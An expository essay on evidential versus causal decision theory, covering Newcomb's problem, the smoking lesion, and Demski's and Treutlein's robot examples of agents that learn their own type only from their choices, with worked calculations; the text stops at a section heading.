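# Forgetting one's past choices to avoid learning one's own type in Newcomb and smoking problems

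## How a choice can tell an agent what kind of agent it is

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. The unknown is usually a fact about the outside world, such as tomorrow's weather or another player's hand, but it can also be a fact about the agent. Suppose a hidden property of a person influences what she chooses and also determines part of what she will win or lose. Her choice is then evidence about the property, and she keeps that evidence as long as she remembers the choice. Whether she should let such evidence guide her, and whether she could ever have reason to get rid of it, depends on an older dispute about what makes a choice good. That dispute began with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

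### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record predicted the choice. If it predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 in that box; if it predicted that the agent would take both, it left the opaque box empty. The agent knows all this, and the contents of the boxes are fixed before it chooses.

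| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who would take one box point to the winners. Nearly everyone who took one box went home with a million, and nearly everyone who took both went home with a thousand. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works the sums for an agent who is 95% confident in the forecast: one box is worth 950,000 on average and both boxes 51,000. (The predictor need not be anything like that good. With these prizes, one box comes out ahead on this reckoning as soon as the accuracy passes 50.05%.)

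Two-boxers read the table column by column. The million is already there or it isn't, and either way the second row, taking both boxes, pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that taking both *dominates* taking one. The textbook adds a friend who can see into the opaque box and signals which choice would pay better. She would signal "both" whether the box were full or empty, so the agent can follow her advice without looking at the signal. Two-boxers compare rich one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer than people who fly economy but didn't get rich by buying the ticket.

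Both camps accept that the choice is strong evidence about the box and that it has no effect on the box. They disagree about which of these should count. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that ranks acts by how good the outcome is expected to be given the news that the agent chose the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what the agent can expect them to bring about, holding fixed whatever it cannot affect. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two so that they differ in a single term. They divide the state of the world into factors $K$ that the act $A$ cannot influence and factors $C$ that it can, and let $u$ measure how much the agent values the result:

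$$\text{EDT:}\quad \sum_K P(K\mid A)\sum_C P(C\mid K,A)\,u(K,C,A)$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \sum_K P(K)\sum_C P(C\mid K,A)\,u(K,C,A)$$

Under EDT the agent weights each unchangeable fact by its probability given the act. Under CDT it uses the plain probability, the same for every act. In Newcomb's problem the only such fact that matters is what the opaque box holds, and that fact together with the act leaves nothing open, so the inner sum drops out. If $q$ is the agent's probability that the million is there, one box scores $1{,}000{,}000q$ under CDT and both boxes score $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$. Taking both wins by a thousand whatever $q$ is. (Causal decision theorists have written their rule in several other ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the versions agree wherever a problem meets their background assumptions.)

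### The smoking lesion

The second standard problem, the *smoking lesion*, is based on a claim tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers had far more cancer than other people. The companies claimed that one genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. This was false, but philosophers stipulate that it is true in the problem. A gene, or a lesion in some versions, tends to make people smoke and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. The question is whether someone who knows this should smoke.

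Under CDT, she should smoke, because smoking adds a pleasure and changes nothing else. Under EDT, she apparently should not, because smoking is evidence that she has the gene. This time the evidentialist looks foolish, because she gives up something she likes without lowering her risk of illness.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, prefers a version that readers will not confuse with real smoking. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before 50, against 10% of people who don't. A second study then traces the pattern to a gene. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die and 99% of non-chewers; among everyone else, 8% and 11%. So gum protects people with the gene and people without it, yet a friend who heard that someone had taken up gum would have cause to worry. (The two studies do not quite fit together, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%, but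 the structure is plain enough.)

Many two-boxers think the two problems are really one, but Yudkowsky argues that they differ in what an agent can achieve by resolving in advance. An agent that can bind itself before the predictor looks has an ordinary causal reason to bind itself to one box, because the predictor will see the resolution and fill the box. Some defenders of CDT agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, though they hold that the act of taking one box is irrational. Resolving in advance to avoid gum, by contrast, doesn't change anyone's genes. In a *Newcomb-style problem*, a prediction of the agent's choice has already settled the reward. In a *smoking-type problem*, one hidden factor causes both a tempting act and a harm, and the act itself is harmless.

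### Three kinds of type

In both problems, the agent has a fixed hidden property, or *type*, that influences its choices and is correlated with what it gains or loses. In the smoking lesion, the type is the gene. In Newcomb's problem, it is whatever the predictor detected in the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fills in the story this way, giving the choice and the prediction a common cause. The predictor could have detected any of several things, which differ in how an agent might learn about them.

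A gene or a lesion is the easiest type to picture. It is a physical feature, separate from the agent's reasoning, and a laboratory could test for it without waiting to see what the agent does.

The type could also be the agent's utility function, which measures how much it wants each possible outcome. Decision theorists normally assume that an agent knows what it wants. Abram Demski drops this assumption in his 2017 essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, where he imagines robots that act on a utility function they cannot inspect.

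The type could also be the decision theory that the agent follows, called its *decision-theoretic type*. Suppose a predictor looks only at this type, filling the opaque box for followers of EDT and leaving it empty for followers of CDT. An agent that finds itself taking one box then has evidence about which theory it follows. The evidence is inconclusive, because other theories also lead to taking one box. For example, an agent that follows functional decision theory considers what would happen if its decision procedure had a different output, and it takes one box because the predictor's forecast depends on that output.

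The philosopher Paul Horwich, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thought that an agent could follow a decision theory without knowing which one. A person may know that her choice comes from her beliefs and desires without knowing the mechanism that turns them into a choice. She may even doubt that she maximizes expected utility. If so, she can still learn something about the prediction from what she chooses in Newcomb's problem.

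A case by Weiner, which Yudkowsky retells, comes close to this. Some people are robots who cannot tell themselves from humans. Robots are programmed to rescue others whenever they can, and they have rockets in their heels that fire only during a rescue. Someone's friend has fallen down a mineshaft, and she must decide whether to jump in. In past accidents every robot jumped and nearly every human held back, so deciding to jump is strong evidence that she is a robot and that her jump will succeed. Smoking is the better choice whatever the smoker's type, but jumping saves the friend only if the jumper is a robot. The dominance argument for smoking therefore has no counterpart here, and a reader who found EDT silly in the smoking case may be less sure in this one.

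### A worked example

The following smoking-type problem is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. It uses the conditional probabilities from a toy model in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* and ten times that model's payoffs.

Half of all agents have the bad type. They all get an illness that lowers their payoff by 100, and nobody else gets it. Smoking raises an agent's payoff by 10.

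| | Bad type | Good type |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | 10 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

Choices match type 80% of the time: four in five of the bad type smoke, and four in five of the good type abstain. Out of 1,000 agents, then, 400 of the bad type smoke and so do 100 of the good type. Of the 500 smokers 400 are ill, so the probability of the bad type is 0.8 given smoking. By the same count it is 0.2 given abstaining. An agent that does not know its type gets these scores:

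- EDT, smoke: 0.8 × (−90) + 0.2 × 10 = **−70**
- EDT, abstain: 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = **−20**
- CDT, smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = **−40**
- CDT, abstain: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = **−50**

So a follower of EDT abstains and a follower of CDT smokes. Under CDT, smoking leads by 10, the value of its pleasure, whatever share of agents has the bad type. Under EDT, the pleasure has to outweigh the bad news, which lowers expected utility by 100 times the difference between 0.8 and 0.2. EDT would favour smoking only if that difference fell below 0.1, which in this set-up means choices that match type less than 55% of the time, so a very weak correlation is enough for EDT to favour abstaining.

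Where does the 80% come from? The question is less pedantic than it looks. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* Demski calls the classic smoking lesion ill-posed for this reason. If everyone followed EDT and knew the statistics, everyone would abstain, gene or no gene, and the correlation that frightened them off would vanish. The example escapes the objection only if its agents do not all reason alike. One way to arrange that is to let the bad type *consist in* following CDT. Followers of CDT then smoke, followers of EDT abstain, each side slips one time in five, and the figures sustain themselves. (That is an inference from the stipulated numbers and not a published result.)

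If the agent takes a reliable test for its type before choosing, it smokes whatever the result, under both EDT and CDT. After a bad result, it compares −90 for smoking with −100 for abstaining; after a good result, it compares 10 with 0. EDT recommends smoking here because of *screening off*, in which knowing one fact makes a second fact irrelevant as evidence about a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this for a cause $C$, a sign $S$ of that cause, and an effect $E$ as $P(E\mid C\,\&\,S)=P(E\mid C)$. Here the type is the cause, smoking is the sign and illness is the effect. Among agents with the bad type, smokers and abstainers fall ill at the same rate, so an agent that already knows its type learns nothing more about its health from smoking. The two rules disagree only while the type is at least partly unknown. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, an agent that can see into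 the opaque box takes both boxes under either rule, which is why a follower of EDT may even pay to keep the box closed.

### Why an agent might want to forget

A choice is still evidence about the agent's type after the agent has made it. Suppose the agent in the example faces the same decision every day, and each day's choice matches its type 80% of the time, independently of the other days. The agent starts at even odds of being the bad type. Each day of smoking multiplies those odds by four, and each day of abstaining divides them by four, so after three days of smoking they are 64 to 1.

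This changes what a follower of EDT does next, if it takes the days one at a time. After three days of smoking, the probability of the bad type would be about 0.996 if it smoked on the fourth day and 0.941 if it abstained. The difference is below 0.1 because the agent is already nearly certain of its type, so it smokes. Three days of abstaining have the same effect, since the agent is then so confident of its good type that one cigarette hardly changes the probability. If the agent's record is erased so completely that it cannot even work out what it must have done, it returns to even odds and abstains again. Its type and its chance of illness remain the same.

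In the smoking case, then, it is hard to see what the agent gains by forgetting, unless it minds the belief as well as the disease. Forgetting looks more useful in a Newcomb-style problem. An agent that follows EDT and has inferred its type from its past choices may find that another choice gives it no further evidence about the opaque box, and so take both boxes. A predictor that could foresee this would leave the opaque box empty, so the agent might seem to have a reason to forget its choices before the predictor examines it. Nobody appears to have published a full treatment of that reason, though Demski's robots come closest. Three answers are available, each starting from a different view of how much evidence the choice provided in the first place.

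Evidentialists hold that an agent should treat its choice as evidence about itself when deciding what to do. An agent deciding whether to smoke should therefore consider that, if it smokes, it probably has the gene. On this view, past choices are also evidence that bears on the next one, so an agent can sensibly ask whether it would be better off forgetting them.

Causalists think the agent should treat its type as fixed, because nothing it does now, including forgetting, can change its genes or a forecast that someone has already made. Forgetting can still be worthwhile on this view, but only for its later effects, such as changing what a future predictor will find.

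The remaining answer is that a reflective agent learns nothing about its type from its choice. If the gene works by producing a craving, the agent can notice the craving before it acts. The craving then screens off the act, meaning that the act gives no further evidence about the gene. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, and Ellery Eells used it in the early 1980s to argue that EDT recommends taking both boxes after all. If he was right, the agent learns nothing new about itself by remembering a choice, so it gains nothing by forgetting. The argument assumes that the agent can identify its type by introspection, which is more plausible for a craving for tobacco than for a decision theory.

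## Robots that can learn what they want only from what they do

Demski's robots cannot introspect at all. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, he tried to build the strongest version he could of the smoking lesion problem, one that would survive his own complaint that the classic problem is ill-posed. He needed agents that all follow the same decision theory but differ in how often they smoke, so he made robots that want different things and don't know what they want.

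Each robot has two parts. The *epistemic module* holds the robot's beliefs about the world as a probability distribution, plus some beliefs about causes if the robot follows CDT. The *decision module* combines those probabilities with the robot's utility function to score every act. The epistemic module cannot access the utility function or observe the decision module at work. It receives only the chosen act. So the robot uses its utility function to make decisions, but it can learn about that function only by inference from its own behaviour. The tickle defence does not apply here, because there is no craving for the epistemic module to detect.

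Demski admits that this is a bad way to design an agent, but he thought it was a plausible extrapolation from the AI systems of 2017 and not a particularly bad model of how people can fail to know their own values. He was mainly interested in any agent that cannot see an important input to its own decisions, and he had no example with a more sensible design.

Half the robots love smoking and half are indifferent to it. Smoking is worth +10 to a smoke-lover and −1 to an indifferent robot, since it has to pay for something to smoke. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter carries a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, including those that have never smoked. The robots know all of this, but they have never seen the list, so a robot can't use its serial number to work out whether it loves smoking.

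| | Robot dies | Robot survives |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |

Half of these cells describe things that never happen, because smoke-lovers always die and the others never do. They still matter because a robot that doesn't know which kind it is has to allow for both columns, and its decision module fills in both using the only utility function it has.

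### How often the robots smoke

The smoke-lover's rows match the payoffs in the previous section's worked example, so the same threshold applies. A smoke-lover that follows EDT will smoke only if the probability of dying given that it smokes exceeds the probability given that it abstains by less than 0.1. The example specified these probabilities, but here they depend on how often each kind of robot smokes, which in turn depends on what the robots calculate from the probabilities. The solution has to be something like a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no robot has reason to depart from if it knows the pattern.

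If no robot ever smoked, the probability of dying *given* smoking would be undefined, and EDT could not score smoking. Demski therefore adds *exploration*, meaning that every robot occasionally acts at random, so that each act has at least a tiny probability, ε.

If all the robots abstain except when they explore, a robot that smokes is no more likely than any other to be a smoke-lover. Smoking is then not evidence of being on the hunter's list, so smoke-lovers would start smoking to get their +10. If instead smoke-lovers always smoke and the others don't, smoking is almost conclusive evidence of being on the list. A smoke-lover then scores smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, so it stops smoking. The equilibrium must lie between these patterns.

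One of the readers who commented on Demski's post worked out where. Let $n$ be the share of smoke-lovers among all robots, $p$ the probability that a smoke-lover smokes and $q$ the probability that a non-smoke-lover does. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{dies}\mid\text{smokes})=\frac{pn}{pn+q(1-n)},\qquad P(\text{dies}\mid\text{abstains})=\frac{(1-p)n}{1-pn-q(1-n)}.$$

Smoking lowers non-smoke-lovers' utility by 1, so they would choose to smoke only if smoking were *good* news. That would require smoke-lovers to smoke less often than non-smoke-lovers, which could not last because smoke-lovers always have more to gain from smoking. Non-smoke-lovers therefore smoke only when they explore, and $q=\varepsilon$.

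Write the smoke-lovers' rate as a multiple of that, $p=k\varepsilon$, and let ε shrink towards zero. Nearly everyone now abstains, so abstaining says next to nothing, and the probability of dying given abstaining is just $n$. In the other fraction ε cancels. Smoke-lovers are indifferent when the two probabilities differ by exactly 0.1:

$$\frac{kn}{kn+(1-n)}=n+0.1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k=1+\frac{1}{9n-10n^2}.$$

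When half the robots are smoke-lovers, $k$ is 1.5. To check this, suppose there are a million robots and the exploration rate is one in a thousand. About 750 smoke-lovers and 500 others smoke. Of these 1,250 smokers, 60% are on the list. A smoke-lover therefore scores smoking at 10 − 60 = −50 and abstaining at about −50.

(A tie gives a robot no reason to smoke at one rate rather than another. Demski's suggestion is to imagine a little noise in the robots' calculations. If smoke-lovers began to smoke more often than 1.5 times the exploration rate, smoking would become worse news and they would cut back. If they smoked less, it would become better news and more of them would take it up.)

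The multiple isn't very sensitive to the mix of robots over most of the range. It is 2.25 when 10% of robots are smoke-lovers, falls to just under 1.5 at 45%, and returns to 2.25 at 80%. It then rises steeply, and at 90% the formula breaks down. This happens because a smoke-lover never scores smoking below −90, even if smoking proves that the robot will die. If more than 90% of robots are smoke-lovers and hardly any of them smoke, a robot that abstains is still nearly certain to die, and abstaining scores below −90. Smoke-lovers would then prefer to smoke, even if smoking proved they would die.

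So they smoke in real numbers, and the equilibrium shifts to a different place. The more of them smoke, the better a sign abstaining becomes, until the two scores meet again:

$$-100\cdot\frac{(1-p)n}{1-pn}=-90\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=10-\frac{9}{n}.$$

With 95% smoke-lovers, a smoke-lover smokes about 53% of the time. With 99%, it smokes about 91% of the time. The commenter's Python simulation agreed with both formulas.

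### Hiding one's type from oneself

In the equal population, a robot that abstains still gives itself a probability of about 0.5 of being a smoke-lover, and one that smokes raises this only to 0.6. Game theorists call it *pooling* when all types behave alike, so that behaviour gives no evidence of type, and the robots come close to this. A poker player who bets the same way on every hand is also pooling, but she does it to hide her cards from her opponents. The robots' behaviour hides their type only from their own epistemic module, because the hunter already has his list.

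The concealment is a side effect of a calculation that counts bad news against the act that would bring it, not a goal of either module. Each smoke-lover gives up the +10 almost every time and gains nothing, since the hunter comes for it regardless. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right about EDT but picked a poor example in Newcomb's problem, where functional decision theory, among others, agrees with EDT's verdict. The robots seem to be a better example, because an agent that takes one box at least tends to end up rich, whereas a robot that follows EDT here ends up with fewer cigarettes and the same chance of being shot.

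This difficulty doesn't arise under CDT. A smoke-lover gets the same scores as in the worked example, −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, while a non-smoke-lover gets −51 and −50. So smoke-lovers smoke and the others don't, whatever the mix of robots. A smoke-lover that follows CDT also learns its type. Once it has smoked, its epistemic module can infer that it is almost certainly on the list, but this inference played no part in the decision.

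In Demski's set-up, an EDT smoke-lover would apparently be no more willing to smoke if it knew that it would forget the cigarette straight afterwards. Demski doesn't discuss forgetting, but this follows from his payoffs. Before it acts, the robot uses the probability of death given that it smokes, which is 0.6. The hunter's list stays the same whatever the robot later remembers, so expecting to forget changes neither score. Memory could affect only the next decision, which a robot that remembers smoking once would approach with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

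Demski also considered whether *updateless choice* would help EDT. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have picked before receiving certain information. This fixes EDT's behaviour in some other puzzles, but the robots never received any information about their type that they could set aside, so there is no earlier, less informed standpoint from which they would choose better. Building a successor that follows CDT would not obviously help either, because a robot's choice of successor can itself be evidence of what the robot wants.

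### Treutlein's counterexample

Demski's tentative conclusion favoured CDT. An ideal agent could take account of every input to its own decision, and for such an agent EDT and CDT would agree. A real agent can't see some of its inputs, so its act becomes evidence about them, and EDT goes wrong by treating that evidence as a reason to act. CDT would correct this error by cutting exactly those connections that would be screened off if the agent could see every input.

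Johannes Treutlein replied in a comment on the post with a version in which the robots have different preferences. His robots don't mind dying. A smoke-lover gains 10 from the pleasure of smoking, but then falls ill and loses 100 unless the hunter kills it first. A smoke-lover should therefore smoke only if it is about to die. Non-smoke-lovers hate smoking either way.

| | Robot dies | Robot survives |
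|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | 10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |

A robot that doesn't love smoking would never choose to smoke, whatever it believed. A robot that finds itself smoking can therefore conclude that it is a smoke-lover, that the hunter is coming and that it won't live to be ill. So a smoke-lover that follows EDT values smoking at about 1 × 10 + 0 × (−90) = 10, against 0 for abstaining, and smokes. One that follows CDT uses the prior probability of 0.5, gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. Since every smoke-lover dies before it can fall ill, this time those that follow CDT end up 10 worse off than those that follow EDT.

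If the prior probability that a robot is a smoke-lover is above 90%, CDT also recommends smoking. But Treutlein suspected that for any prior short of certainty, some choice of payoffs would make CDT give the wrong recommendation.

His argument for EDT needs a qualification that he didn't give. If we put Demski's exploration back in, and smoke-lovers happen to be in the habit of abstaining, the few robots that smoke do so at random. Smoking is then no evidence of a robot's type, so EDT scores it at −40, as CDT does, and the smoke-lovers go on abstaining. Smoking becomes attractive under EDT only when at least nine in ten smokers are smoke-lovers. So EDT can get the 10 in a population where smoke-lovers already smoke, but it won't necessarily lead them to start.

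Treutlein also traced the problem to the cells of Demski's table that never come true. When a smoke-lover calculates the expected utility of smoking, it allows for the possibility that it is a non-smoke-lover but values that possibility with a smoke-lover's utility function. It puts +10 in the cell for "smokes and survives", though the only robots that smoke and survive would value the experience at −1. The probability and the utility it multiplies together therefore rest on different assumptions about which type of robot it is. Treutlein argued that this mismatch is how a robot gets what he called back-handed information about its desires from its acts.

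The consistent way to do the sum, he thought, is to let each type value its own outcomes. With $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the two types and $U_1$ and $U_2$ for their utility functions, the score of an act $a$ is

$$E[U\mid a]=P(S_1\mid a)\,E[U_1\mid S_1,a]+P(S_2\mid a)\,E[U_2\mid S_2,a].$$

Both kinds of robot now get the same score for the same act, so they behave alike, and their acts give no evidence of their type. The results below come from putting both sets of payoffs through the formula, which Treutlein didn't do. In Demski's original case, smoking scores 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining scores −50, so every robot smokes, including those that would rather not. In Treutlein's own case, smoking scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 and abstaining scores 0, so nobody smokes, and the smoke-lovers lose their 10 after all. The repair makes the calculation coherent but has a serious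 drawback, because each robot now acts on an average of its own desires and those of the robot it might have been, instead of on its own.

### The magic sword

Another commenter defended CDT's verdict with a different story that uses almost the same numbers. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, and a person doesn't necessarily know which she is. An enchanted sword guides any good person who takes it up to heroic deeds, but makes an evil person itch horribly for the rest of her life. A good person values taking the sword at 10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil. An evil person values the same two outcomes at 0 and −100. Leaving the sword alone is worth 0 to everyone.

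Suppose a good person believes that most people in the kingdom are evil. As far as she knows, she is probably evil too, so it would be rash of her to pick up the sword. Under CDT, she should leave it unless she is more than 90% sure that she is good.

The commenter allowed that a human being might do better. She might imagine wielding the sword, notice a warm feeling at the thought of heroic deeds, reason that an evil person wouldn't have had it, and take the sword. But then she is using information that the problem doesn't grant her. The case for leaving the sword is meant for people who can learn about their own reasoning only from the decision it produces. The commenter added that such people must also never have faced an earlier decision on which good and evil people choose differently, since otherwise a good person could have learned from it that she was good.

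The defence is weaker than it seems. By the commenter's figures, an evil person expects at best 0 and at worst −100 from the sword, so she would never choose to take it. Anyone who takes it after doing the sum must therefore be good. Refusal seems prudent partly because readers naturally picture villains grabbing magic swords, but the payoffs rule such villains out. Still, the qualification about Treutlein's smokers applies here too. If good people always leave the sword, people only ever pick it up by accident, so holding it is no evidence of whether someone is good or evil.

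Treutlein's table seems to favour EDT when it is about tobacco and CDT when it is about a sword. This should make us suspicious of arguing from verdicts at all. *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) makes this complaint about decision theory in general and quotes Demski's first post as an example. According to the essay, a strong feeling that an act is right is no reason for doing it. The feeling can help someone find a reason, but that reason has to be convincing by itself. The essay's reason in the smoking lesion is that choosing isn't about managing the news, which also seems to be what the ostrich-like robots get wrong. In Treutlein's case, the reason is that an agent shouldn't ignore something it is in a position to know. These reasons don't conflict, so it makes sense to look for a rule that respects both.

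### The football mug

Demski wanted such a rule. His first attempt, made in the comments, compared each act only with its alternative. The agent supposes that it smokes, updates its beliefs about its type, and calculates how much better off it is than if it had been made to abstain with its type unchanged. It does the same for abstaining, then picks the act with the larger gain. This works in Demski's own case, where a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking and loses 10 by abstaining. Demski thought it also worked in Treutlein's case, but Treutlein calculated that the gain from abstaining is 90 − 100$P$, where $P$ is the probability of being a smoke-lover given abstaining. With equal numbers of each type, $P$ is at most 0.5, so abstaining gains at least 40 and smoking gains only 10, and Demski conceded the point.

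He said that Treutlein's comment had brought him close to giving up on CDT altogether. In October 2017 he returned to the question with an example without robots. An absent-minded football fan can never remember which team he supports, but he knows that when he buys something on impulse, it is almost always his own team's merchandise. He would love a mug with his team's crest and would hate one with another team's. He is standing in front of a shelf of mugs from several teams and has to decide whether to buy one.

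Suppose there are five teams, the right mug is worth 10, a wrong one −10, and his impulses are right 95% of the time (these figures are made up). Under EDT, buying a mug is excellent evidence that it is the right one, so the purchase scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, and he buys it. Under CDT, his choice can't affect his allegiance. Each mug has a one in five chance of being the right one and scores 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so he buys nothing. It is hard to side with CDT here, because a fan who follows it ignores a reliable way of getting the mug he wants.

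(Someone might object that a true follower of CDT or EDT has no impulses, so that this problem is as ill-posed as the old smoking lesion. Demski's answer is to let the fan's decision procedure add a minute bonus to the score of anything from his own team. The bonus is too small to outweigh a real difference, but it breaks ties between mugs that otherwise look alike.)

The mug and the robots seem to call for opposite lessons. Demski's way of reconciling them is that EDT mistakes evidence for influence, while CDT, in refusing to make that mistake, throws out the evidence as well. An agent ought to learn whatever its choice can teach it about itself, and then choose by consequences. He put this as a condition that the chosen act $a^{*}$ has to meet:

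$$a^{*}\in\arg\max_{a}\;E\big[U\mid a^{*}\text{ is chosen},\,do(a)\big].$$

The expression $do(a)$ means bringing an act about from outside, which changes its effects but gives no evidence about its causes. To test an act, the agent supposes it has learned that it will choose that act, and updates all its beliefs accordingly, including those about its type. Then it holds the type fixed and asks which act would have the best effects. The act passes if it is the best one. Demski borrowed the idea from *correlated equilibria* in game theory, where an outside source tells each player what to do, and the arrangement is stable if every player still wants to follow the advice after hearing it. He named the rule *causal-evidential decision theory*, and soon realised that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already proposed the same condition, called *ratifiability*.

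In the original robot case the rule gives a clean answer. A smoke-lover that learns it will smoke infers that it is doomed, and smoking still beats abstaining by 10. If it learns that it will abstain, smoking would again be better by 10, so abstaining fails the test. Non-smoke-lovers abstain for the corresponding reason. The rule also gives a sensible result for a machine that might have suffered a hardware fault. Suppose that a certain action would be strong evidence that a cosmic ray had corrupted the machine's computation. On learning that it was about to take that action, the machine would prefer to shut itself down safely, so the action fails. (Demski was careful to say that this might not make a corrupted machine any less likely to take it.)

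| Case | EDT | CDT | Acts that pass Demski's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover, original payoffs | almost never smokes | smokes | smoking |
| Smoke-lover, Treutlein's payoffs | smokes, if other smoke-lovers do | abstains | smoking and abstaining |
| Football fan | buys a mug | buys nothing | every mug, and buying nothing |

### Too many acts pass the test

The table's last column shows the trouble with the rule. A smoke-lover with Treutlein's payoffs that learns it will smoke knows it is going to die, so it is glad to smoke. One that learns it will abstain can't tell whether it will live, so smoking looks too dangerous and it is content to abstain. The fan is worse off, because the rule eliminates none of his six options. If he learns that he will take the red mug, he infers that red is his team and wants no other mug, and the same goes for blue and green. If he learns that he will buy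 nothing, he learns nothing about his team, and no single mug is worth the risk. Demski saw that bad choices could become self-fulfilling, and he had to assume that something selects the right equilibrium for the fan to end up with the right mug.

Demski worried that having the agent pick whichever passing act has the highest expected utility would bring back EDT's old mistake, because the agent might then favour an equilibrium in which its behaviour hides information. That doesn't happen in any of his cases so far. In the original robot case, for instance, abstaining would hide the smoke-lover's type, but abstaining doesn't pass the test. He had to change the payoffs once more to produce a case where abstaining passes.

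Suppose the smoke-lovers among Treutlein's robots hate being smoke-lovers, and assign it a utility of −1,000. Smoking and abstaining both still pass the test, because the −1,000 depends on a robot's type and applies whatever the robot does. But their expected utilities differ. If smoke-lovers smoke, a robot that smokes knows it is a smoke-lover and expects 10 − 1,000 = −990. If they all abstain, a robot that abstains has an even chance of not being a smoke-lover and expects 0.5 × (−1,000) = −500. Choosing by expected utility therefore favours abstaining by a wide margin, even though abstaining doesn't change a robot's type. A smoke-lover that abstains loses the 10 it could have had, and in return only gets to think it less likely that it is a smoke-lover.

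Of Demski's examples, this one comes closest to an agent with a motive for not knowing its type, but the motive rests on the same confusion that led the original robots to abstain. The robot dislikes *being* a smoke-lover, and its utility function doesn't depend on whether it *believes* it is one. If the belief also made it suffer, ignorance would have some value to it.

To remedy this, Demski applied CDT a second time, to choose among the acts that pass. He then noticed that CDT needs probabilities, and it isn't clear which ones to give it. If the agent uses all its information, it knows which equilibrium it is going to select, and any equilibrium looks fine to an agent that knows it will select it. He concluded that there was apparently no good general answer. In other problems, no act passes. Suppose someone wins a game by showing the side of a coin that a skilled predictor didn't expect.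 As soon as she learns that she is going to show heads, she will want to switch to tails. For such cases, Demski resorted to randomising.

### How much ignorance the case needs

All these difficulties depend on an agent that can't see part of what drives its decisions, and natural examples of such agents have been hard to find. A commenter on Demski's first post tried to give one, in which an agent may attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent puts its chance of success at 50%, but it can give up 10 to run a computation that will move that chance to either 1% or 99%. Running the computation first is worth 34.5 on average, while attempting the mission without it is worth −450. The commenter claimed that EDT would go wrong here, because an agent that always runs the computation first, and attempts the mission only when the result is good, could take the fact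 that it was attempting the mission as evidence of a 99% chance of success, and so skip the computation.

Demski replied that EDT isn't nearly that bad. A wagging tail is a sign of a happy dog, but someone who wags the tail by hand learns nothing about the dog's mood. An agent that follows EDT knows this because it conditions on everything it knows about what it is doing. In the mission case, it knows that it hasn't run the computation. The commenter later agreed that the example conflated two ways of dividing the process into computing and acting, but kept it as a measure of how badly designed an agent has to be before EDT and CDT lead to different choices.

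Demski soon made that thought more exact. *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, which he posted at the end of October 2017, contains a short proof that the two theories allow the same choices if the agent knows the probabilities with which it is going to act and if nothing except those probabilities determines the act. Knowing them screens off the act from whatever hidden causes lie behind it. Applied to the robots, this is a larger assumption than it sounds. With equal numbers of each kind, smoke-lovers smoke at 1.5 times the exploration rate and the others at exactly that rate, so a robot that knew its own rate would know its type. (Demski later attached a note to the post saying that he had become much less optimistic about its general line, because the framework cannot express a well-known puzzle about a blackmail letter.)

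Demski returns to self-knowledge in *Coherent Care* (2026), where he calls a decision problem *calibrated* for an agent if the agent's expectations match what really happens when someone puts its decision procedure into the problem. The classic smoking lesion fails this test for CDT, because an agent that knows it would smoke with or without the gene can't believe that the statistics apply to it. The robots do much better, since their own calculations produce their smoking rates. But Demski also says that agents without introspection should still learn about their own behaviour over time, and his 2017 robots face their decision only once.

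Suppose the robots faced the decision repeatedly and remembered everything, with an exploration rate of 1%, equal numbers of each kind, and smoking rates that stayed at 1% and 1.5%. (The rates wouldn't stay quite constant, since a robot's calculations would shift as it learned.) A smoke-lover would then need roughly 2,700 decisions, on average, to reach odds of twenty to one that it was a smoke-lover, whereas the agent in the earlier worked example reached 64 to 1 in three days. The robots' record holds far less information about their type, so they would have little to gain or lose by forgetting it.

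## The reply that a reflective agent already knows its type

The tickle defence replies that an agent with an ordinary view of its own mind might learn nothing about its type from its choices, and so have nothing to forget. Demski had to hide his robots' desires from them to make their choices informative, and even then smoking raised a smoke-lover's credence that it was a smoke-lover only from 0.5 to 0.6.

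### Cravings and decisions

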